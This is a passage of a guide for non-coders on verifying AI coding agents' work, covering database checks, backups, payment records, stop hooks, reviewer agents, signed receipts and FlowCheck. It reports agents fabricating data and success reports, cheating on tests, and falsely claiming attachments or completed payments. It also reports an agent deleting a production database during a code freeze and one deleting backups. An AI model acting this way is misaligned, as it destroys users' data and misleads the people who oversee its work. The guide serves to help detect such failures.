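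A builder reading such a document should treat the notes as claims and the recorded output as artifacts. The output can still come from a poor check, since Showboat will accurately record a passing test run full of stand-ins. The tool also has a command that removes the latest entry, which Willison included for when something goes wrong. An agent can use it to drop a failed attempt, so a document in which everything works may leave out failures. The transcript should still contain the removed attempt.

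Willison has also seen agents edit the document directly, so a builder may want to rerun it with the tool's "verify" command. The tool's documentation page, *Showboat* (2026), calls these documents "reproducible proof of work" because they can be rerun.

If the agent runs "verify" and reports that everything matched, that report is another unverified claim. The builder can run it with one terminal command, or have the hosted test service run it. Some mismatches will be harmless, because outputs that include the time or a new record number change on every run. Running the document again also repeats its effects, so a demonstration that places an order will place a second one. It's best to ask for demonstrations that use the development database or only read data.

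Showboat's weakness is common because an agent can often write to the place where the record of its work is stored. METR reported in 2026 that agents had fabricated accomplishments or presented them misleadingly, according to Smyth and colleagues. For important decisions, such as whether to take real payments, the builder should prefer a run they started themselves on a machine the agent doesn't control.

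## Database contents and records kept by outside services

Tests can pass while a real visitor's message goes missing. To check whether the contact form saves what people send, the builder can look in the database and then at records that other companies keep.

### Tables, rows and queries

In a database table, each row holds one thing, such as a message, and each column holds one detail about it. Suppose the contact form's table, called "messages", has 41 rows. The newest four are:

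| id | created_at | name | message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 2026-10-05 09:12 | Ana Ruiz | Do you open on Sundays? |
| 44 | 2026-10-05 16:40 | Test User | Hello |
| 45 | 2026-10-06 11:03 | Ben Okafor | Can I change my booking? |
| 46 | 2026-10-07 08:55 | Mia Lund | Please call me back. |

The database numbers rows as they arrive, and deleted rows leave gaps, so the last id can be 46 in a table of 41 rows. The "created_at" column holds the timestamp.

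A query is a written request to the database, usually in a language called SQL. An agent might run this one:

```
SELECT name, message
FROM messages
WHERE created_at >= '2026-10-06'
LIMIT 5;
```

The query selects the name and message from up to five rows dated 6 October or later. The database returns Ben Okafor's and Mia Lund's messages. A builder doesn't need to learn SQL, but it helps to recognise WHERE, which sets a condition rows must meet, and LIMIT, which caps how many are returned.

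### What a pasted result leaves open

If the agent pastes those two rows as proof that the form works, the result doesn't show which database they came from. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the connection setting DATABASE_URL leads to the development database in the agent's sessions and to the production database in the published app. Another workspace setting can have the value "production" without having anything to do with the app's data, so an agent could easily misread it.

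The result also leaves out 39 of the 41 rows. The builder can use it to check whether new messages arrive, but not whether last month's messages survived an update. They should ask for the query along with its result, and for an unfiltered count of the table's rows.

The agent may also have put the rows there itself. In a post on Replit's forum, *LOL, "I have some concerning news about your existing data"... Database gone*, a user quotes an agent that found every data table empty, as well as the users table, which it had "restored" with a default user. A later query of the users table would have returned a row that no customer had created.

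A program that inserts rows can usually give them any date, so a time stamp doesn't prove when a row was added. The builder can search the transcript for INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE, the SQL words for adding, changing and removing rows. If one appears, there is good reason to ask what the command did. Their absence is only weak evidence that no rows changed, since many programs change rows without those words appearing in the transcript.

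Replit's agent can't change the production database directly, but it writes the app's code, which can add sample rows when the published app starts. On some older projects, the builder can also choose to copy development data into production when first publishing. Replit warns that this data may include test accounts and sample records.

### Counting before and after

A stronger check is to look at the data in the platform's table view, which displays tables much like a spreadsheet. On Replit, the builder opens the Database tool, selects the production database and then "My Data". The view opens in read-only mode, so browsing can't change the data.

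At 14:05 on 7 October, the builder opens the messages table, clears any filters and notes the total of 41 rows and the newest id, 46. The builder uses the total instead of counting the rows on the screen because many table views show one page at a time. At 14:07, the builder opens the published address on a phone and sends a new input, "copper kettle 582". After a refresh, the table should have 42 rows, and the newest should contain those words.

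The new row's timestamp might be 13:07. Many databases record time in UTC, the international standard, which is an hour behind British clocks in early October, so a difference of exactly one hour is harmless here. A timestamp of 12:31 would need an explanation.

| Rows after one message | What the newest row holds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | The builder's words, at the right time | The form saved the message |
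| 42 | The first few words only | The form or the database cut the message short |
| 42 | Somebody else's message | A visitor wrote at the same moment, and the builder's message is missing |
| 43 | The builder's words, twice | The app saved one message two times |
| 41 | Mia Lund's message | The form didn't save it, or saved it in another database |

The count is most useful on a quiet site. If a form receives six messages a day, the chance that one arrives during a given two minutes is less than 1%. A shop that takes 300 orders an hour would get about ten in that time, so the builder couldn't reliably tell from the total whether a particular order was saved and would have to search for the fresh input instead. The count could still reveal that the app had deleted 200 other orders, which a search for one order would miss.

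Next, the builder can confirm which database they are looking at. The message from the phone is already good evidence that the published app writes to this one. To check whether the preview uses a separate database, the builder can send "tin whistle 309" from the preview. On Replit, the production table should stay at 42 rows and the development table should gain one. If both messages land in the same table, the preview and the live version share a database. That is normal on Lovable, but on Replit it suggests an old setup that the company wants users to leave.

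Sometimes no fresh row appears because the app uses a database the platform doesn't manage. Replit's tool lists only its own databases, so Replit advises looking for a second connection in "Secrets", the page that holds passwords and keys. Its documentation explains how to compare the connection addresses, but these include the database password, so the builder should compare them by eye and never paste them into a chat. Some apps use Supabase, another database service, instead. Supabase's guide, *The Vibe Coder's Guide to Supabase Environments* (prashant, 2025), explains how to keep copies of the database separate.

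The same method works for changes and deletions. If the builder moves a booking from Tuesday to Thursday, the bookings table should have the same number of rows and one changed date. If it has an extra row, the app may have made a second booking and kept the first. Deleting the booking should remove a row, though some apps keep the row and mark it as deleted.

A table view usually gives the owner access to everything, so it can't show whether the app hides one customer's rows from another. Testing that still requires the check with a second account.

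### Jason Lemkin's project on Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's agent and posting about it on X. Lemkin is an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. The project went wrong in ways that a database listing alone might not have revealed. Much of the public record comes from his posts and screenshots of the agent's messages.

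On 17 July, Lemkin complained that the agent "kept covering up bugs and issues by creating fake data, fake reports", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. The next day, he reported the deletion of the production database. His complaint about fake data was therefore about ordinary faults in the app, not an attempt to hide the deletion.

The deletion happened during a code freeze, when the agent was supposed to change nothing. An account on Lemkin's site, SaaStr, puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. Fortune (2025) gives similar figures.

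According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the screenshots show the agent writing that it had run a database command without permission because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty. This admission is still only a claim. If the database already looked empty before the command ran, the admission doesn't establish that the command removed the records.

Lemkin wrote that Replit, by which he seems to have meant the agent, then told him a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) was impossible because every version of the database was gone. He went on to write, as quoted by LatestLY, that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollback as covering database changes.

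Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on 20 July, writing that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and calling this unacceptable. TechTarget reports that he also said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents. That would mean the agent made its false statement about recovery out of ignorance, while SaaStr's account calls it deception. According to Fortune, Lemkin allowed for either possibility. Masad's response, as Fortune and TechTarget report it, didn't address the invented data.

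Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the main change Replit announced, a separate development database for each app, which was then in beta. Masad also promised better rollback, agent access to the documentation, and a mode for planning without changing the project, which Replit later released as Plan Mode. NDTV reports that he offered Lemkin a refund and promised a review of the incident.

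Separating the development and live databases addresses the deletion most directly. SaaStr admits that Lemkin's team had never imagined the preview and the live app would share a database. It also argues that a planning mode doesn't enforce a code freeze. Neither separate databases nor a planning mode prevents an agent from filling a development database with invented people, and if a builder publishes that data, those people will appear in the live app.

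Testing with fresh input can't reveal invented records that are already in the table, so the builder has to compare the table with a source the agent didn't write, such as the spreadsheet the records came from. Checking all of the executives, about 1,200 people, would take days, but a random sample works well. If 5% of the rows are invented, checking 20 rows gives a 64% chance of finding at least one, and checking 60 gives a 95% chance. The builder should choose the rows, because the agent might choose selectively. To find missing people, the builder picks names from the spreadsheet and looks for them in the table.

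Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's account of the deletion instead of relying on it. To check a claim that data is lost, a user could first read the platform's recovery documentation and ask its support staff.

### The inbox that should hold the email

A row in the messages table is not evidence that the form also sent the owner an alert, so the builder has to check the owner's inbox.

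An agent's account of an email can be wrong even when the email exists. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) reports a joint exercise in which the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea gave three models twelve office tasks in simulated workplaces. In one task, an agent had to send a new employee a welcome email with the staff handbook attached. The email said that the handbook was attached, but the command that sent it included no attachment. Two steps earlier, the agent had noted that it couldn't read the file and wouldn't be able to attach it.

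An automatic judge caught the mistake by examining the command itself. A builder can do the equivalent by having the app send the email to an address they own and opening the attachment, since the subject line and text would both have looked right.

In another task, agents sometimes guessed an address instead of looking it up. Six emails for one employee went to an address ending in "angsana.com" instead of "angsanacapital.com". The agents were office assistants, not coding agents, and Baek and colleagues give these cases as examples, without a rate for false claims. But an app that sends email can easily have the same faults, for example if the coding agent has typed a made-up address for the owner into the code.

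The builder should also follow any link in the email, since a password-reset link written during development may lead to the preview. An email that arrives proves only that one message reached one inbox, and customers with other email providers might find theirs in spam or not receive it at all. If nothing arrives, the sending service's list of messages can help locate the fault. "Delivered" on such a list generally means that the recipient's mail system accepted the message, which may still have gone to spam.

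### The payment provider's dashboard

Baek and colleagues also traced a task in which an agent had to book flights. The agent clicked the Pay button and reported seeing a "Payment has been completed" message, but the next view of the browser still showed the payment form. After another click, it reported seeing the reservation details, again without looking at the page. It then created two events in a real Google calendar, with flight numbers and the status "confirmed".

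Google Calendar stored those two events, but the agent wrote their contents. An outside service's record is strong evidence only for what the service itself did. The calendar shows that somebody created the events, while the airline's or payment provider's records would show whether anyone had paid.

For a payment page, the builder should sign in to the provider's site directly and check which mode the dashboard is in. Providers such as Stripe have a test mode, where special card numbers work and no money moves, and a live mode for real charges. The payment lists in the two modes can look almost the same. An app published with its test settings will typically accept the agent's test card and refuse a customer's real one.

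To test the live mode, the builder can create a temporary item at an unusual price, such as 1.37, and buy it from the published address with their own card. The live list should then include a successful payment of 1.37 at the time of purchase. The builder can then refund it, though the provider may keep its fee.

This shows that the provider took the money, but not whether the app recorded the sale or gave the customer what they paid for, so the builder also needs the orders table. If the table has 14 orders marked as paid on one day and the dashboard has 13 successful live payments, one customer may have received goods without paying. If the figures are reversed, a customer may have paid and received nothing. Equal totals can hide one fault of each kind, so with small numbers it's worth matching orders to payments one by one.

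### The host's list of published versions

The host is the company whose servers run the published app. Many hosts have a page that lists each version with the time it went live, whether publication succeeded, and sometimes its commit identifier. If the agent fixed the form at 15:20 and the newest successful version went live at 14:50, visitors don't have the fix. The page also helps identify misplaced artifacts, because a screenshot of the live site taken at 15:00 must show the 14:50 version, which lacks the fix.

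When the host doesn't show the commit, the builder can ask the agent to print a version number at the foot of every page and change it with each publication. The builder can then see which version reached the browser, which the host's page can't show. Browsers sometimes keep an old copy of a page, so a visitor may see the old form for a while after the new one goes live.

An app can publish successfully and still be broken or incomplete. When a Replit app is published, Replit copies changes to the database's tables and columns but not its triggers, which are routines the database runs automatically after an event, such as a new row being added. If the agent used a trigger to alert the owner, the alert could work in development but never be sent in production.

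Publishing can also remove data. If the agent has renamed a column, Replit asks the builder to confirm that it is the same column under a new name. Without that confirmation, the column's data is lost. The table would still have 42 rows, so a count wouldn't reveal the loss. Besides counting the rows before and after publishing, the builder should open an old row to check that its details are still there. Replit offers a temporary copy of the production environment for trying such changes first.

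### The list of backups and a trial restore

A list of backups shows that the service saved something on certain dates, but not that anyone can restore the data. Lemkin's case shows why someone needs to check this rather than take the agent's word for it.

The builder can find out with a trial restore, preferably into a separate copy so that the live data is unchanged. In the earlier example, the message "copper kettle 582" reached the table at 14:07, so a copy restored to 14:06 should have 41 rows and not include that message. If it has 42, the builder may have chosen the wrong time zone or opened the live database by mistake. The builder should then read a few old rows and try to open an uploaded file, since files are often stored outside the database and may need their own backup.

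Neon, which used to host Replit's development databases, describes a feature that opens an earlier version of an app with its old data in a temporary environment before the user commits to restoring it. If a platform can only restore over the live database, the safest time to test a restore is before launch, when the tables hold only trial records.

Replit's *Data recovery* describes different methods for restoring the development and production databases, so restoring one isn't practice for restoring the other. The development database returns to a checkpoint, a saved state of the project, but only if the user selects the database as well as the app. The production database returns to a chosen moment within the last 7 days on the Core plan, or 28 days on the Pro and Teams plans. A builder who checks the records once a month could discover a loss after both periods have ended.

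Production data and the app's code also have to be restored separately. If the agent renamed a column on Tuesday and the builder restores Monday's data, Tuesday's code will query a column that doesn't exist. Replit advises restoring the database, rolling back the app to the matching checkpoint, and publishing again.

The agent may also be able to delete the backups. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post that someone copied to a FreeBSD forum, a founder reports that an agent in Cursor deleted his company's production database and its volume-level backups (copies of the whole storage disk) in nine seconds, with a single command to the hosting company, Railway. This is one party's account, but anyone can check for the same weakness by asking their host whether the agent's access key can delete backups.

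A simple precaution is to download the important tables regularly and keep the files where the agent can't access them. The user whose agent "restored" a default user had done something similar and still had the data elsewhere. These files contain customers' personal details, so they need a password or an encrypted disk. They also need testing, which can be as simple as opening each file and comparing its row count with the live table's.

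## Automatic checks and second agents

Checking the database by hand after every change takes time, and a builder who makes ten changes a day will probably start skipping checks. Software can do part of the checking in several ways. Each compares the agent's work or report with something else, and each still requires the builder to trust someone or something.

| Check | What it compares | What the builder has to trust |
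|---|---|---|
| Fixed gate | A script's result with the result that counts as a pass | The script, which the agent often wrote |
| Reviewing agent | The changed code with the request | The reviewer, and any agent that passes on its findings |
| Report checker | The agent's claims with the transcript | The checking model and the transcript |
| Receipts | The agent's claims with a protected record of its commands | The program that runs the commands and keeps the record |
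| Flow rules | The code with rules the builder sets by clicking | The analysis tool, and the builder's own choice of rules |

### Gates that run before the agent may finish

Anthropic describes several ways to make Claude Code check its work before it stops. The simplest is to ask for the check in the prompt. A stricter way is to type "/goal" with a condition, such as all tests passing. A separate evaluator checks the condition after every turn, and the agent keeps working until the condition is met. If the agent stalls, however, Claude Code eventually ends the run with the goal still set, so a builder returning to an unattended run should check for this before reading the report.

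A stop hook is a stricter check that runs a script whenever the agent tries to end its turn. If the script fails, Claude Code makes the agent continue. According to Anthropic, a hook runs every time, whereas the instructions in CLAUDE.md, a file the agent reads at the start of each session, are only advice.

However, Claude Code overrides the hook and ends the turn after eight consecutive blocks. An agent that can't repair the contact form will eventually stop, and it may still report success. A finished turn therefore doesn't prove that the check passed, so the builder should ask for the full output of the hook's last run.

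For the contact form, the script could send a message from the preview containing a random word, then look for that word in the messages table. The builder can ask Claude in plain language to write the hook, and the command "/hooks" lists the ones in place. The list doesn't show whether a hook checks the right thing, so the builder can break the code on purpose, as with the tests, and see whether Claude Code still lets the agent finish. The agent may also be able to edit the script and the hook settings, so the builder should watch those files for changes, just like the test files.

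An agent can also cheat to pass a gate, as happened with the impossible tests. GPT-5 cheated much less on those tests when it could stop and ask for human help, so the builder can request a hook that also lets the agent stop if it says plainly that the check still fails.

Anthropic gives no figures for how many false reports a gate prevents. The nearest evidence comes from *OpenComputer* (2026), which tested agents on ordinary desktop software. Fixed checks written as programs agreed with human reviewers on 113 of 120 tasks, while a model that judged the agent's steps and screenshots agreed on 95. The programs could read the application's exact state, which the model had to infer from the screenshots. But the researchers wrote their checks for tasks they had designed, and a script that an agent writes quickly for one form may be less reliable.

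According to *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026), tools that manage several agents establish that an agent followed the agreed steps and declared itself finished, but not that its output is correct. A "Completed" label in such a tool may still look like the result of a gate.

### A second agent as reviewer

The builder can have another agent check the work instead of a script. Anthropic recommends a reviewer that starts with a fresh conversation and sees only the changed code and the criteria it should meet. The reviewer doesn't see the first agent's reasoning, so it is less likely to adopt the same assumptions.

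Anthropic warns that a reviewing model told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound. Its complaints are therefore weak evidence of a fault, and Anthropic advises asking it to report only gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements.

For a builder who can't read code, a reviewer that accepts broken work is the greater risk. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 customer-service sessions in which a program had checked whether the agent achieved the right result. Advani gave 295 of them to five judge models and asked whether the task was complete. He measured how well the judges separated false claims of success from real successes using AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

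No combination of judge and instructions scored above 0.65, even when the instructions included a checklist or the full task specification. The judges rated sessions with confident phrases, such as "successfully" or "all set", as more complete whether or not the agent had succeeded. Removing the agent's closing message didn't lift any judge above 0.65 either, so hiding it from a reviewer may not be enough. On a second set of tasks, where agents left only a list of their actions, the best score was 0.54, and the judges tended to mistake a long list for success.

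Advani used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and studied mostly customer service, so current models may judge coding work better. He also found that, among failed sessions, agents claimed success in 45% of the airline cases and 47% of the retail cases, but in only 3% of the telecom cases, where a simulated customer could check the result independently. Agents may report more honestly when the other party can see whether the work succeeded, though Advani cautions that it would take more settings of this kind to establish the cause.

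Output from the first agent's tools can also mislead a reviewer. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) studied formatters, which put a tool's results into words. For example, a search that covered one folder out of nine might print only "no problems found". In the three groups of cases about scope, completeness and uncertainty, reviewing models accepted a false answer 90 times out of 90 when the wording was misleading, but rejected the same answer every time when the wording was clear.

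The researchers then tested remedies on 46 false answers, using reviewers from different companies than the agent's model. Asking a better question didn't help on its own, and supplying the missing facts alone helped only partly. The reviewers rejected all 46 only when they had the facts and were asked whether the answer was correct. A builder who adds a reviewer model from another company but gives it the same material may therefore gain little.

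When Smyth and colleagues measured overclaiming, they gave the model that judged the reports a list of the files each agent had opened, so the model didn't have to rely on the agent's account.

Another weakness of reviews by helper agents is that the verdict usually reaches the builder through the lead agent, which may not have verified it, as Anthropic acknowledged about Opus 5. So "the reviewer found no problems" is itself only a claim. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) rechecked ten announcements of finished fixes in a working multi-agent system by searching the code for the item each announcement named and for a place that used it. Forty percent of the claims about code failed. The sample is small, and in two cases the agent may have made the fix but named the wrong file. Even so, other agents that trust such an announcement may skip their own precautions.

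A reviewer is most useful to non-coders when it returns something they can try. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system that breaks the agent's work into claims, decides what each one requires, runs checks and reviews the evidence. On 445 recorded attempts at terminal tasks, it judged success more accurately than the strongest model judge in the comparison. In one case, a benchmark had accepted a program that broke a condition stated in the task, and the system kept an input on which anyone could see the program fail.

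A builder can ask for the same thing in ordinary language. It's best to start the reviewer in a new session, instead of having the first agent start it, and to read its answer directly:

> Below is what I asked for, in my own words, and the address of the preview. Another agent built it. Try to show that it doesn't work. For each fault, give me steps I can repeat in the app, what should happen and what happens instead. Report only faults that break something I asked for, and list the parts you couldn't try.

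If the reviewer finds that two people can book the same slot, the builder can confirm it in a minute. If the reviewer finds no problems, the builder still has to check the parts it listed as untried.

### Comparing the report with the transcript

A reviewer can also check the agent's report instead of its code. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to do this, after sorting false claims into the categories described earlier. It uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out the checkable claims in a report and compare each one with the transcript up to that point. It then labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and gives the evidence and its reasons.

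They tested it on 2,356 claims that people had already labelled. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

The main score, macro-F1, combines several measures. Precision is the share of flagged claims that really are unfaithful, and recall is the share of unfaithful claims that the tool flags. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high:

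F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

FaithDetector's F1 was 88.91% for unfaithful claims and 97.21% for faithful ones. Its macro-F1, the average of the two, was 93.06%. The plain request scored 80.42%.

Most claims are true and both methods recognise most of the true ones, so macro-F1 understates the difference that matters to a builder. The counts below are the whole numbers that match the published percentages.

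| | Plain request | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged, out of 484 | 289 (59.71%) | 421 (86.98%) |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 195 | 63 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 78 | 42 |
| Share of unflagged claims that were unfaithful | 9.8% | 3.3% |

About 21% of the claims were unfaithful. A claim that passes the plain request is about half as likely to be unfaithful as an unchecked one, and a claim that passes FaithDetector is about a sixth as likely. For example, FaithDetector caught the false "infinite scroll" claim, which the plain request missed. But it also raised a false alarm about the file that the installation command created.

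These results may overstate FaithDetector's performance. The researchers who designed it also supplied the labels, and they acknowledge that the detector and the labels may share errors. The reports came from the same collection as the cases on which the categories were based, although the researchers excluded sessions they had used in development. They recommend the tool as support for human review, not a replacement, and warn that agents trained to satisfy an imperfect detector might learn to evade it.

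FaithDetector is a research tool, so a non-coder would probably need help to run it. But anyone with the transcript can make the plain request, and a more detailed request may do better. This one draws on the questions that Yang and colleagues suggest for reviewing a report:

> Here are an agent's report and the transcript of its session. List every factual claim in the report. For each one, quote the command output that supports it, or write "no support". Check that the output covers every page and condition the claim mentions, and that it comes from the right version and the right copy of the app. If the agent changed the code after running the command, say so.

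Nobody has tested this wording, and the study doesn't show how much of FaithDetector's advantage came from the categories. The builder should also remove passwords, access keys and customers' details before giving a transcript to another company's model. The people who compiled the sessions for the study used two programs to remove such material before publication.

Comparing an agent's report with the transcript catches misstated evidence, but a report can match the transcript and still be wrong about the app. If a deletion command reports success but leaves the files in place, the transcript supports the false claim that they are gone.

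### Receipts for commands

An agent that can edit files on the builder's computer might be able to change the transcript that Claude Code stores there. Receipts are meant to make this tampering detectable.

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, relies on the fact that the model doesn't run commands itself. It asks the surrounding program, the runtime, to run them, and the runtime produces a receipt in four steps:

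1. It runs the command and keeps the output.
2. It calculates a hash of the input and another of the output. A hash is a short code that almost certainly changes if the text changes at all.
3. It signs the hashes, the name of the tool and the time with a secret key that the model doesn't have.
4. It gives the model the output and the receipt's number, which the model has to cite in its answer.

A checker then compares the answer with the receipts. If the agent cites a receipt that doesn't exist, it has invented the command. If it reports five emails and the receipt records three, it has misstated the result.

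Basu tested the system on 1,800 made-up exchanges, two-thirds of them with planted errors, and reports that it caught 91% of the errors and raised false alarms on 4% of the clean exchanges. The 91% doesn't quite match his detailed results, because the test had equal numbers of six kinds of error and the detection rates for the six average 87%. The rates ranged from 78.4% for invented sources to 94.2% for invented commands. The tasks were personal-assistant work, such as searching email, so the results may not carry over to coding.

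Basu notes that anyone who obtains the secret key can forge receipts. A coding agent that can run commands on a computer may be able to read a key stored there, so the receipts are more trustworthy if the signing happens on a machine the agent can't access.

A genuine receipt can also be attached to the wrong claim, as when the receipt for Tuesday's test run appears beside a claim about Thursday's code. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) address this in *Actions with Receipts* by linking the exact sentence the agent wrote, the passage it relied on, the steps that came before it, and the version of the source. Their system detected 1,275 of the 1,280 swaps they made between claims, sources and runs. When they moved a receipt from one claim to another, their system detected 99.2% of the swaps, compared with 18% for a system with ordinary citations and a separate log.

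Their method uses hashes but no secret key, and it assumes that the program keeping the record doesn't falsify it. They tested it on agents that answer questions from documents, but the principle also applies to software. A receipt that identifies its commit would expose many of the misplaced results described earlier.

Receipts can show that a command ran and what it returned, but not whether it was the right command. If the agent ran a command that only printed "message saved", the receipt would be genuine and would match the agent's statement about the output. The health check of the old production system and the add-on's test with a stand-in for OpenCode would also have produced valid receipts.

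Hu and colleagues show that genuine evidence doesn't guarantee that a claim is supported. Their system rejected all 144 receipts they had tampered with. But when they left the receipts intact and used 16 misleading claims that shared enough words with the source, a simple rule for judging support accepted all of them. In a larger test, the simple rule wrongly accepted 32.3% of unsupported claims, while a stricter rule that also looked for conflicts between claim and source wrongly accepted 7.3%.

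Receipts have to be built into the agent's software, so a builder can't get them by asking the agent. Until platforms offer them, the closest substitute is a record made somewhere the agent can't write to, such as the log of a hosted test run.

### Rules about where information must go

*FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) starts from what the builder wants, whereas the checks so far start from what the agent did or said. Vir, Chilton and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable each build four web apps in four stages, and found 23 failures in apps that otherwise seemed to run. In 11 of the failures, an action on the screen had lost its connection to its intended effect or never had one.

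In their main example, a shopper enters a discount code and presses "Apply". The page announces "Discount applied!", but the code never displays or saves the new total. To catch this with FlowCheck, the builder opens the app with the tool's panel on top and clicks on the Apply button, the box for the code and the total. FlowCheck turns the clicks into a rule, which it writes like this:

P(w(total, r(promoInput)) | A(applyPromoBtn)) = 1

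The formula means that whenever the user presses Apply, the app must write a new total that depends on the code in the box. The "= 1" means always, and "= 0" would mean never. The notation comes from probability, but the tool accepts only those two values. The builder doesn't have to write or read the formula.

FlowCheck then uses CodeQL, which turns source code into a searchable database. FlowCheck finds the code that runs when someone presses Apply and looks for any path through it that ends without writing the total. In the example it finds one, so the rule fails. For a rule that a value must survive a reload, it checks that the code saves the value and reads it back when the page opens. It never runs the app, and the same code and rules always give the same result.

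In a test, the researchers wrote 14 to 21 rules for each of four apps modelled on Amazon, Twitter, Airbnb and Slack, then planted 30 faults that broke some of those rules. FlowCheck caught all 30 with no false alarms. Three AI models searched the same code for bugs, and the best result, 26, came from Claude Opus 4.7 with the most detailed instructions. The models sometimes found a planted fault but dismissed it. In one case, the button for saving a favourite did nothing for one class of customer, and a model dismissed this because the app had no such customers yet.

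This comparison favours FlowCheck, because it had the rules that the faults broke, while the models had at most a list of features and a checklist. The result shows that the tool checks its rules reliably, but not that a builder would think of the right rules. When the researchers let the models write rules for one of the apps, the models caught somewhat more of its seven faults. Claude went from five to six, DeepSeek from three to five, and Gemini from three to four. But more than half of Claude's rules were invalid, mostly because of errors in syntax or names.

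FlowCheck can't detect some faults. It checks where a value comes from, not the arithmetic, so a discount of 2% instead of 20% would pass. For the contact form, it can check that pressing Send passes the message to the server, but the builder would still have to look in the messages table to see whether it was saved.

FlowCheck also can't fully check apps made with React or Vue, two popular toolkits that build the page while the app is running. The researchers asked for plain JavaScript in their study, and a builder who doesn't may well get an app the tool can't fully check. Their code is public, but a builder would probably need help setting it up. Vir and colleagues have not yet tested FlowCheck with its intended users, so it is unknown whether builders can write useful rules or understand the results.

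## What people who cannot read code manage to check

Researchers haven't tested most of the simpler checks with non-coders either, and they know more about what builders say they check than about which faults builders catch. The evidence consists of a survey, a review of online accounts, a few observations of people at work, and the records of a teacher who tested her own app.

### What builders say they do

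Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 vibe coders: 54 with no programming training, 54 novices and 54 professional developers. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that finds people for online studies, and collected answers in February 2026. Of 181 responses, they dropped 13 that were incomplete and 6 that came back too quickly for anyone to have read the questions. Participants chose their own group and rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the median rating for each of seven statements, which are shortened.

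| Statement | Non-coders | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI code sometimes looks correct but behaves incorrectly | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| AI code looks correct but hides deeper problems | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| I test or review the code carefully before using it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I usually run the code once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I ask the AI to find or fix its own mistakes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
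| After an error, I prompt again instead of debugging | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

All three groups tended to agree that code can look right and be wrong. Only the last two rows show a statistically significant difference. Non-coders were more likely than professionals to respond to an error with another prompt, and more likely than either other group to give up. These differences are modest: group membership accounts for about 4.5% of the variation in answers about prompting again and 6.8% in answers about giving up. On a separate question, about 45% of professionals said they always check AI code before using it, and the only people who said they never do were non-coders.

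Fawzy and colleagues suggest a gap between perception and action, in which people at every level recognise the risk but only those with experience are equipped to deal with it. They offer this as a hypothesis because they didn't watch anyone work, and people may mean different things when they say they test carefully. A professional who agrees with that statement may have read the code and written tests, while a non-coder may have clicked through a few screens. The researchers also chose a sample size suited to medium-sized differences, so groups that look alike in the table may still differ a little.

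The survey item closest to asking for evidence was whether people define tests or checks before or while they prompt. The median was 4 in every group, with no significant difference between groups. If those answers are accurate, non-coders ask for checks about as readily as professionals do, and their difficulty is in judging the results.

Practice may explain the differences better than job title. When Fawzy and colleagues accounted for coding habits, the three group labels no longer predicted how people checked code. People who spent more hours a week coding without AI checked more often and re-prompted less often. But nearly half of the non-coders never code without AI, so group and habit overlap too much to separate cleanly in a sample of this size.

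The results may not fully apply to people who use coding agents. Among the non-coders, 77.8% used ChatGPT, 5.6% used Claude and 1.9% used Cursor, and fewer than a third built web or mobile apps. Many of them were probably describing small scripts from a chat window.

The same researchers had earlier collected what practitioners write about their own habits. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2025), in *Vibe Coding in Practice*, extracted 518 accounts from 101 blog posts, articles and other online sources. Of these, 132 concerned checking:

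- In 48 accounts (36%), people skipped testing and review.
- In 38 (29%), they tested the code carefully or edited it by hand.
- In 24 (18%), they simply trusted the code.
- In 13 (10%), they handed the checking back to the AI.

The researchers had a separate label for people who ran the code and took a successful run as proof that it was correct, but they applied it to only two accounts. That figure is misleading because their definition of skipped testing already covers people who relied on the code running without errors. In the later survey, people in all three groups commonly ran the code once to see if it worked.

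These percentages are shares of accounts, not of people, and they probably make vibe coders look more careless than they are. The review excluded experienced developers who had checked the code critically throughout, and people are likely to write about a disaster more often than about careful testing.

Asking an agent to check its own work has some value. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents working on tasks in a terminal. Once they had a complete solution, they tried to check it 99.5% of the time. When a check reported an error, the error was real in about 93% of cases. But many wrong solutions passed, and the agents repaired only about half of the errors they had correctly found. A builder should therefore take a reported problem seriously, but treat a clean result as weak evidence.

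*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites an analysis of livestreamed sessions in which one non-professional pasted 31 error messages in a row into the prompt. According to *Can you feel the vibes?* (2025), a study of students found that beginners mostly prompted, while advanced students more often reviewed and changed the code. Pasting an error message is sensible for someone who can't read code, but an agent can make the message disappear without repairing the feature, so the builder has to try the feature again after each fix.

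### A teacher tests her own app

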